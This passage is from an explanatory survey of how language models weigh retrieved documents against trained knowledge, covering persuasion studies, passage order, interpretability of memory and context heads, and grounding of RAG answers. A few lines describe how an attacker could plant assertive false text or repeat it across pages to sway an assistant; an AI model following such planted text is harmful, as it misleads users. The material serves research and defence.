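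Of the 31 models, 17 were clearly more likely to give the true capital when the country's name was common. Pythia-12B gave it in 10.9% of cases for the rarest tenth of names and 74.5% for the most common tenth. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect, giving the true capital in 11.4% and 9.3% of cases, respectively.

Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Pythia models on 300 billion. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that with as much training text as Qwen3 had, a model may learn even rarely mentioned capitals well enough that frequency stops mattering. They also suggest that the frequency estimate may not match Qwen3's training data, which is not public. The first explanation would also reconcile their result with Jeripity Venkata's, because capitals are easy facts for a large model, whereas PopQA includes many facts that even strong models get wrong. If that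 explanation is right, popularity predicts resistance only where it separates facts the model knows well from facts it doesn't.

Augenstein reports that models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicted their behaviour better than popularity did. This is unfortunate for RAG, because facts that change are the ones that most need updating from a document. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But most of his questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry needn't involve the fact in question.

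### Model size, training and wording

Larger models generally rely more on trained knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.53 between a model's size and how often it kept its trained answer. This is partly because small models have less trained knowledge. None of the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could name any author in the book questions, so they had no trained answer to conflict with the false statement.

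Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models kept their trained answers when the supplied text conflicted with them. The rate fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and by 5.0 points in the "Reasoning" versions of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 points in the "Instruct" versions of Ministral-3. A developer who moves to a new version of a model can't assume that it will handle conflicts as the old one did.

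When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent, coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the supplied text more often. This was the only change that affected every model in the same direction. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the largest was in a Qwen3 model, which went from 39% to 97%. This supports Xie and colleagues' result with newer models and a different dataset.

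Some of the other changes had odd effects. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question increased how often Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered the rate for one Ministral-3 model by 38.8 percentage points. Including the false sentence twice brought the rate for every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

In another test, the researchers changed the statement to say that the wrong city is *not* the capital. Pythia-12B then chose that city 9% of the time, down from 51%. The smallest Pythia model still chose it 97% of the time, about as often as before, so it seems to do little more than copy a name from the document.

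The form of the question mattered most. With a plain question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital. When the text after the false statement instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the true capital 95% of the time, possibly because "Of course" after an obvious falsehood reads like the start of a correction.

The paper's abstract gives the maximum effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, but the main text gives 95. The smaller figure matches a test on the Pythia models alone, and the larger one comes from repeating the test on all 31 models. Both tests used raw text without the formatting that chat products add, so the effect on a finished assistant could be smaller.

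The way someone states a false claim also affects whether a model follows it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London." They then asked the model whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model counted as following the claim only if it answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. They used only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the claim.

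Averaged over 16 open-weight models, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children were more persuasive than average. Suppositions, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France," were also more persuasive than average. Hedged statements, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive.

Some of these differences are reasonable. A brother's opinion is weak evidence, and someone who says "suppose" may want the model to play along. But talking to a model as if it were a toddler adds no evidence. An attacker who plants false text can choose the most persuasive of these styles with no extra effort. Augenstein reports a related pattern in real documents, where models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because it is direct and assertive.

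Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less than smaller ones did, and that instruction-tuned models usually followed them less than base models. Qwen3-8B was an exception, following false claims more after post-training. Fouilhé and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this, although the two studies used different prompts. Agreement between studies of the same model is a better basis for predicting its behaviour than a general trend across models.

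### When the documents contradict each other

A RAG system usually supplies several passages, and some may support the model's trained answer while others contradict it. Xie and colleagues tested this by supplying one passage for each side. They measured the memorization ratio, which is how often a model keeps its trained answer rather than switching to the contradicting one. On PopQA, ChatGPT's ratio rose from 3.7% with only the contradicting passage to 43.0% with both, and GPT-4's rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4 kept its trained answer about 80% of the time.

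The researchers call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which still chose the contradicting answer more often than its own. But ChatGPT did treat short passages differently depending on which answer they supported. When the researchers cut the passage supporting ChatGPT's own answer down to just the answer, its choices hardly changed. When they did the same to the contradicting passage, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%.

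The number of passages on each side had a large effect. This is how often three models kept their own answer on PopQA:

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

Counting passages is a poor way to find the truth when several websites have copied the same mistake. It also gives an attacker a reason to publish a false claim on more than one page.

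The order of passages can matter as much as their number. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second, so it strongly favoured the later passage. ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and order made almost no difference to GPT-4.

Splitting a passage can also make a model less likely to follow it. StrategyQA answers often depend on several facts. When Xie and colleagues presented the facts supporting ChatGPT's preferred answer as separate pieces, the model switched to the opposing answer, whose supporting passage was intact, in 38.2% of cases. RAG systems routinely split documents, so how they split them could affect which answer a model gives.

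Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied disagreements between documents on a larger scale. Their dataset, CONTEXTCONFLICT, has 5,781 examples of six kinds. Three kinds have a correct answer, and the best score among seven models was far from perfect on each:

| Kind of conflict | What the model has to do | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
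| Temporal | Work out which claim holds at the relevant time | 68.0% (GPT-5) |
| Misinformation | Reject plausible false evidence | 61.5% (GPT-5) |
| Inferential | Find the right conclusion when lines of reasoning disagree | 44.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |

The temporal result matters for any assistant whose document collection keeps old versions. Even with dates attached to the statements, GPT-5 got almost a third of these questions wrong and Llama-3.1-8B got four fifths wrong.

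In the other three kinds, the documents give different opinions, describe different people or things with the same name, or differ in how specific they are. The model should write a summary that covers all of them. To estimate how much each document contributed to a summary, Yang and colleagues removed documents in every possible combination and used a separate small model to measure how much less likely the summary became. A document's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average drop caused by removing it.

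When documents described different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's summary. These examples averaged about three documents, so an even share would have been about a third. For differing opinions, the first document's share was 35.0%, still above an even share. All seven models favored the first document, and shuffling the order didn't help because whichever document then came first had the advantage.

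Xie and colleagues found that some models favour later passages, so a designer can expect order to matter but can't assume which position a model will favour. Checking whether the documents support each statement won't reveal this problem. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, summarised differing opinions, it used the documents unevenly even though they supported 92.5% of its claims.

### A checklist for a new case

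No study has combined all these factors into one formula. A designer can still consider them one at a time, starting with the instruction, which had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

| Question to ask | The document is more likely to win if | Trained knowledge is more likely to win if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt name a source? | It says to use only the document | It says to use the model's own knowledge, and the model follows such instructions well |
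| Does the model know the fact? | Its closed-book answers are wrong or vary | It gives the same correct answer however the question is worded |
| How good is the document? | It is fluent, plausible and consistent | It contains clues to the original answer or an absurd claim |
| How does it state the claim? | It is assertive or cites an authority | It hedges or reports someone's belief |
| What else is in the prompt? | Nothing supports the trained answer | An earlier turn or another passage supports it |
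| How many passages are on each side? | Most contradict the trained answer | Most agree with it |
| Does the fact change over time? | It is fixed | It changes often |

Suppose a visitor asks a film website's assistant who directed an obscure film, and the assistant finds one page that names the wrong person. The assistant will almost certainly repeat the error, because the page is well written, nothing contradicts it, and the model probably didn't learn the director's name in training.

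If the film is famous and the assistant named the right director earlier in the conversation, it will probably still follow the page, but the prediction is less certain. After answering correctly about the most popular subjects, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer in 71.0% of cases. (Jeripity Venkata's discussion gives 94.6% for these subjects, but in his results that is the rate for the least popular ones.) Adding a second page with the correct name should make the switch less likely, though nobody has measured by how much for GPT-5.5.

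The checklist predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Most of the percentages come from tests that pair short questions about films, books and capitals with false statements that researchers wrote or generated. Augenstein warns that such tests exaggerate how often models reject a document, and that conflicts are rare in real search results. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) used a more realistic test. It collected the top ten Google results for each question and had people label the kind of conflict, because even questions chosen as likely to produce conflicts did not always do so.

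Order, post-training and phrasing also affect different models in different directions, so a designer has to test a particular assistant to learn how they affect it. The designer can take questions that the model answers correctly without documents, alter the answers in realistic documents, and run both through the assistant's actual prompt. The test should include several wordings of each question and put the altered document first in some runs and last in others. It is worth repeating whenever the model or the prompt changes.

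## Tracing the choice inside the network

Tests like these show which answer a model gives, but not how it produces that answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while answering, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Much of this work uses small open-weight models and a prompt from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023): "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model learned "Warsaw" in training, but the supplied text gives "London".

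### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network.

The residual stream connects the layers. For every token, the network keeps a vector that at first represents only that token, and each layer adds two updates to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this as

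x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last token into a logit for every possible next token. Because that vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each part of the network contributed to each logit. If the contributions add up to 9 for "Warsaw" and 10 for "London", "London" is e^(10−9) ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "Warsaw".

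Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the vector at its current position. At the end of the prompt, a head that puts most of its weight on "London" can copy that name into the answer. Another head may put its weight on "Poland" and retrieve something the model associates with Poland, such as "Warsaw".

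A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. Researchers often describe it as a memory in which the first set of weights detects patterns in the vector and the second set adds the information associated with them. If the vector represents Poland, the layer may add information about Warsaw. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the weights of attention heads also contain some trained knowledge.

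### From "Poland" to an answer

Jin and colleagues traced prompts of this form through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They used only countries whose capital the model could correctly name. They then switched off parts of the network a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed.

In the early layers, the feed-forward sublayers mattered most. They seem to add related information from training to the vectors of words such as "Poland". Switching off the feed-forward sublayers in the late layers had little or no effect.

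Information from the question then moves to the last token. To find out when, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to other words by setting it to zero. Blocking attention to "capital" in the early to middle layers hurt the answer, as did blocking attention to the question's "Poland" in slightly later layers. By about the middle of the network, the vector at the last token therefore represents something like "capital of Poland".

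The two answers arrive in the second half of the network, mostly between layers 24 and 48. When the model was going to answer from its trained knowledge, blocking its attention to the false capital made the true one more probable, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the true one less probable. The sentence "The capital of Poland is London" thus contributes to both answers, because the model can copy "London" from it and "Poland" prompts the model to recall "Warsaw".

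A model recalls a fact by adding up partial clues. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) separates attention heads that respond to the subject of a question from those that respond to the relation, such as "plays the sport of". Each kind also promotes some wrong answers, but the right one usually scores highest because several contributions support it. These heads can also wrongly retrieve a fact about the subject that nobody asked for.

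Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one with the true capital and the other with a false one. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it from its weights. An answer that matches trained knowledge can therefore come from the supplied text.

### Two ways to look inside

The logit lens shows a model's intermediate predictions. Researchers take the vector at a middle layer and convert it into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. If "Warsaw" is the most probable token at layer 20 and "London" is the most probable at layer 30, something between those layers changed the prediction.

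Fouilhé and colleagues, whose 31 models appeared in the previous section, applied the logit lens to 500 prompts about capitals in each of several conditions. At every layer they calculated

gap = log P(false capital) − log P(true capital)

In all four model families, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the network, so the late separation that Jin and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL also occurs in much newer models.

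The logit lens can show that an answer is readable at a given layer, but not that later layers use it. An answer that isn't readable may still be present in a form that the final conversion doesn't pick up. The method is also less reliable in early layers.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network causally affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that both include the sentence about London but differ in one respect, such as the instruction "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". The researcher saves the output of one part of the network (its activation) from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the answer changes from "London" to "Warsaw", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

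This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, but it applies only to the model and prompts tested. It doesn't show that the part does nothing else, or that no other part could do the same thing.

### Memory heads and context heads

To find heads that favour one of the two answers, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the logits of the true capital and the false one. Some heads consistently favoured the true capital (memory heads), and others consistently favoured the false one (in-context heads, which Jin and colleagues call context heads).

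They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, so that it suppressed the answer it normally supports. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers giving the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract says 88%), and the share giving the true one fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only to about 50%.

The head's weights mainly promoted words related to geography. When the researchers used the same setting on facts from other fields, the model gave fewer answers that matched either its memory or the supplied text, and more that matched neither. The head helps the model recall capitals, but it isn't a general switch between memory and text.

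Jin and colleagues got broader results by switching off a group of heads instead of one. They ranked the heads using only questions about capitals, with a form of patching that isolates each head's effect. Switching off the heads that worked against trained knowledge raised the share of answers drawn from it from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. When they instead switched off the heads that worked against the text, the share of answers drawn from the text rose from 50.3% to 88.8%.

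The effect was weaker for other kinds of fact. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from trained knowledge rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. The researchers didn't test what else the models lost when the heads were removed.

This method was appealing partly because these older models followed instructions badly. GPT-2 XL used its own knowledge about capitals in 12.5% of cases when the prompt told it to, far less often than with no instruction. Several current models follow such an instruction well, at least with short documents, so there is less need to remove heads from them.

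A more basic objection is that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, as Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, according to Fouilhé and colleagues. A head that promotes "Warsaw" after one false sentence may promote "London" after a slightly different one. The effect of changing several heads at once also isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects. If these findings hold, "memory head" describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt, and a designer can't find the heads once and rely on them for every document.

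### When the passage is right and the answer is wrong

In the capital tests, the text is false. RAG systems more often have the opposite problem, where the passage is right but the answer departs from it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in Llama-2-7B, using answers in which people had marked hallucinations, defined as statements that contradict the retrieved text or lack support in it.

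They gave each answer two kinds of score. The external context score measures the similarity in meaning between the word the model is writing and the passage words that a head weights most heavily. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changed the predicted word, using the logit lens just before and just after that layer.

The average context score was lower in hallucinated answers for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, which carry words from one place in the text to another. The late feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated answers. The researchers conclude that these layers add too much trained knowledge while information from the passage gets lost. In most cases, the heads found the right words, but the model did not keep that information as it wrote.

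The first half of this result follows partly from how the score is defined, since an answer that departs from the passage will usually be less similar to it, whatever the cause. The researchers therefore also changed parts of the network directly. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying the late feed-forward layers lowered the probability of correct answers more than the same changes elsewhere did. This shows that correct answers depend on these parts, but not that the parts cause most hallucinations in ordinary use.

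To detect hallucinations, ReDeEP subtracts the context scores from the knowledge scores, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The table shows how often it would rank a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each model, the table gives the result from the better of the method's two versions.

| Model | ReDeEP | Best rival method |
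|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 |

The lead is small on this dataset but larger on a second one for the two Llama-2 models. Turning up the copying heads and turning down the late feed-forward layers whenever the score was high also reduced hallucinations somewhat, based on GPT-4o's comparison of the answers.

### A single direction that controls the source

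Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point where a model chooses between the supplied text and its trained knowledge, before it retrieves either answer. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". They counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always used the text would score zero.

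Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other, but the answer from the text stayed improbable until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the instruction, which later layers seem to use to retrieve the answer. This fits the late separation in the logit-lens results, because a model can select a source well before the answer becomes readable.

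The researchers then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction that carries the instruction. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and a model's position along it is one number. To set that number to a chosen value c, they replaced the vector h at the last token with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The first two terms remove h's component along the direction, and the third replaces it with the chosen value. With no instruction in the prompt, the model should answer "London" when c = 6 and "Warsaw" when c = −6.

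This gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of questions, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training on the task. That version scored 73%, far better than with written instructions. In the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, the direction helped only when the prompt included worked examples.

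Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, though each model family needed its own. The Llama direction also worked on simple arithmetic and on questions that take an extra step of reasoning, while the single memory head failed outside geography. This is probably because the direction encodes the instruction rather than any particular fact. It worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the text. The models had more trouble when the text changed only one step of a calculation.

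### Conflicts in code and within the weights

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested whether such methods carry over to programming, where a library may change after a model's training. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems, then told each model that a function it had used was no longer in Python. The changes were invented, but real updates cause the same kind of conflict.

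The models mostly kept using the old function. Naming a replacement that worked identically didn't solve the problem. When models avoided the old function, their code was correct less often if the prompt had offered a replacement. The largest model often used both functions.

To detect conflicts, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the residual stream. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. When one trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners was tested on code, its accuracy mostly stayed near 50%, which is chance, but peaked at 80.65% in a few layers of the largest model. This is some evidence of a general "conflict" signal in that model, but the peak overstates the accuracy a designer should expect, because it comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the results.

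Steering was weaker still. The researchers added or subtracted a vector to push the model towards one source and counted how many of the answers that had not already followed that source switched to it. The best average for any model and dataset was 23.1%. Steering code with a probe trained on questions succeeded 12.6% of the time in the largest model. (The abstract presents the 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is the success rate itself.)

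Conflicts within the weights also show up in late layers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, invented 1,000 people with two contradictory biographies each, which might name different universities, and another 1,000 people with one biography each. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and a second copy on a version without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew steadily more certain of the next word until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy trained on contradictions became less certain, while the other kept growing more certain. Three other models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

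The researchers also tried JUICE, which Li, Chen and Tong developed in response to the role-switching problem. JUICE runs the model twice, saving the outputs of useful heads in the first run and adding a stronger version of those outputs in the second. It switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people, depending on the model, but in only 48% to 78% for real-world facts.

They found no fixed set of heads that handles conflicts in general. When they patched the heads that mattered in at least half of the invented cases, the answer switched in 3% to 29% of real-world cases. Their search was fairly coarse and left out the feed-forward layers, so a shared mechanism may still exist. But the result is consistent with Li, Chen and Tong's objection that the important heads vary from case to case.

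The finding on conflict with the broadest support in newer models is the late separation of the two answers. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't retest individual heads, so their results from 31 models don't show whether those models also have memory heads and context heads.

### Answering or declining

When neither source gives a model a good answer, it must either guess or decline. Anthropic's 2025 circuit research examined how its models handle known and unknown entities, such as famous and obscure people. A circuit is a group of parts that together produce some behaviour. Misfires in the circuits that recognise entities can produce hallucinations. For instance, if a model treats an obscure chess player's name as familiar, it may invent a career for her.

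Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when their own activations indicate that a question is unanswerable. They measured the choice just before the model writes its first word:

margin = highest logit of a word that starts an answer − highest logit of a word that starts an abstention

Abstentions start with phrases such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, meaning the likeliest opening of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the likeliest opening of an abstention.

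They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did register a difference, but it was still positive for an average of 27% of them.

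To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. During training, they also pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The parts whose gates resisted the push made up the circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of all parts, depending on the model.

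The parts that favour answering tended to come earlier. Even when a model ended up declining, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then fell sharply. In the failures, this late correction was too weak. Moderately amplifying the parts that favour declining reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at 1,000 times the normal strength, some unanswerable questions still got an answer.

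The names of the two groups are a simplification. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers, but only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. These parts seem to hold much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a developer can't stop a model from guessing by deleting them.

The researchers instead trained a small classifier on the circuit's activations to make the decision. It was right 81.4% of the time, versus 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The method addresses only questions that have no answer, either in the available material or in general, so it does not cover cases such as a model confidently giving the wrong birthday for a real person.

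### What a designer can use

All these methods need access to a model's activations. People who use a closed model through a company's interface can't read or change the activations, so they have to rely on instructions, good documents and checks on the finished answer.

For a team that runs its own open-weight model, the classifier from Nguyen and colleagues is the most practical option. It also improved decisions in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and it beat the margin for all 12 models on two datasets not used in its training, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. A logistic regression on the same activations gave most of the benefit. The team would first have to find the circuit in its own model, using labelled answerable and unanswerable questions, and then choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

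ReDeEP could help decide which answers a person should review. With an AUC of 0.75, it would rank a faithful answer as more suspicious than a hallucinated one about a quarter of the time, which is too often to use it to block answers automatically. Its tests cover only Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Minder and colleagues' direction is worth trying if a self-hosted model of about that size doesn't follow written instructions about which source to use. If the instructions work, they are easier to change and test than the direction. Removing or rescaling individual heads is still a research method for small open models, and a team that tries it should test the model's other abilities as well as its answers about capitals.

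## Answering when the supplied text covers only part of the question

Even when supplied text doesn't conflict with a model's trained knowledge, it may be accurate but leave out something the user asked about. The model can then fill the gap with that knowledge.

### How much of an ordinary answer the text supports

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues measured this mixing in nine models in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024). They built a dataset called WikiAtomic by using GPT-4o to split 200 Wikipedia articles into "atomic" sentences that each carry one fact. For example, a sentence giving Mariah Carey's date and place of birth became two. They gave each model up to 50 of these sentences with the prompt "With this information, tell me about [topic]".

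The researchers split the answers into sentences in the same way. A separate program then scored each answer sentence from 0 to 1 for how clearly it followed from the supplied sentences. The researchers attributed sentences that scored above 0.5 to the text and the rest to trained knowledge. In one example, the text gave four facts about the Boeing 717, including that it has two engines. GPT-4o repeated all four and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers. The researchers attributed this added claim to trained knowledge.

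The table gives the percentage of each model's answer that the researchers attributed to trained knowledge.

| Model | 10 sentences supplied | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 32 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52 | 33 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 39 | 34 | 31 |
| Phi-3 | 76 | 63 | 58 | 51 |
| Average of all nine | 44 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

The paper describes the share as "up to 30%", but its averages are slightly higher, and the share for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was still above half with 50 sentences of supplied text. On average, the share stopped falling at about 30 sentences, so supplying more text beyond that did not remove the additions.

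In a follow-up, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, turned the method into a general framework called CoPE (Context and Parametric Evaluation) and added Spanish and Danish. Its main score is

grounded share = 100 × (answer sentences that follow from the text) / (all answer sentences)

CoPE uses a different scoring program, which works in all three languages. Its threshold of 0.7 gave results closest to those of the earlier method. To check it, the researchers assembled answers from ten sentences that were in the text and five about unrelated topics, so the correct share of supported sentences was 66.7%. CoPE's average in English was 66.9%. This test was easy because a sentence about an unrelated topic is much more obvious than an extra fact about the same aircraft.

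In English, most of the six models levelled off at a grounded share of 70% to 75%. The two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen3-235B, reached only about 55%, possibly because their longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the text. Ungrounded sentences became more common towards the end of an answer, especially when the text was short, probably because the model had used most of the supplied facts by then and kept writing. A reader who can check only part of an answer should therefore start with the end.

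The models also used the later parts of the text less than the beginning, even though the longest text had only 50 short sentences. Shuffling the sentences changed this pattern by only about 5%, so the pattern depends mainly on position rather than on Wikipedia putting the important facts first. An answer can therefore leave out a point that the text covers.

Both studies measure whether the supplied text supports a sentence, not where the model got it. The researchers chose Wikipedia because most models have trained on it, so a sentence that matches the text may still have come from training. If a sentence doesn't match, it may be a recalled fact, an inference or an invention. A result of "30% trained knowledge" therefore means only that 30% of the answer has no clear support in the text.

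Much of that 30% may be true. The researchers estimated how much using FActScore, a method that checks each sentence against a reference such as Wikipedia. In the 2024 study, accuracy improved as the models received more text and levelled off at around ten sentences. In the 2025 study, answers with a higher grounded share were also more accurate. The 2025 result is partly an effect of the test, because the supplied text came from Wikipedia, and a sentence that repeats it will usually pass a check against Wikipedia.

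Additions are riskier when the topic is new to the model. Tao and colleagues asked models about the university protests of April 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training. Without any text, most models replied that they lacked information, but Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B answered confidently. When given two sentences, every model used them, but some added facts from elsewhere. With 50 sentences, the models added little. The test covered only one topic, but it suggests that a model given a small amount of text may start answering from it and then add outside material to complete the answer.

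Telling a model to use only the supplied text helps, though the size of the effect differed between the two studies. In the 2024 study, this instruction removed nearly all the additions. In the 2025 study, a similar instruction raised the grounded share of Llama 3.2 90B only from 70.5% to 75.9%, and a longer one that also asked for balanced use of the whole text raised it to 78.7%. The studies used different models and thresholds, which may explain the difference. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, every model always followed such an instruction, but the document always contained an answer and the question was short, whereas a request like "Tell me about" gives a model much more room to add things.

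### Testing whether the text is sufficient

An extra fact about an aircraft, one that isn't in the supplied text, does little harm if the text already answers the question. It matters more if the model can't answer without it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases with a test that needs only the question and the text. The text is sufficient if at least one answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text.

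"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to that question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place as its answer. A′ doesn't have to be true. The online shop's policy is sufficient for the question of where to send the kettle, even though the warehouse has moved. A system can therefore apply the test while it is running, without being given the right answer.

The text also has to answer the question without guesswork. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient to show where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes it clear that the country is France. Text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself counts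 as insufficient.

People applied this definition to 115 pairs of questions and texts. Many of the texts contained closely related material but not enough to answer the question. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, and its labels matched the human ones in 93% of cases, compared with 87% without the example. Searching the text for the known right answer gave 81%, but a system in use doesn't have the right answer to search for. The sample is small, and 93% amounts to about eight mistakes, so the true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

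The researchers used Gemini's labels to sort questions from three public datasets. One of them, Musique, has questions that require combining two to four facts. Even the passages supplied with the dataset were insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions tested.

When the text was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Otherwise, they either declined or gave a wrong answer, and all of them gave many wrong answers. Gemma 27B, the smallest model, had particular trouble avoiding wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also got fewer questions right. When the text was sufficient, models were right more often, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

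A model can answer correctly from insufficient text in several ways. It can guess, which gives it an even chance on a yes-or-no question. It can also fill in a missing connection. One question asked about the original voice of the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, so the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Joren and colleagues think that most of the correct answers came from facts the model could recall without any text.

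### Why weak passages can make a model decline less

One might expect an irrelevant or incomplete passage to do no harm, since the model can ignore it. But Joren and colleagues found that all three of these models declined fewer questions once they received passages:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
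| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

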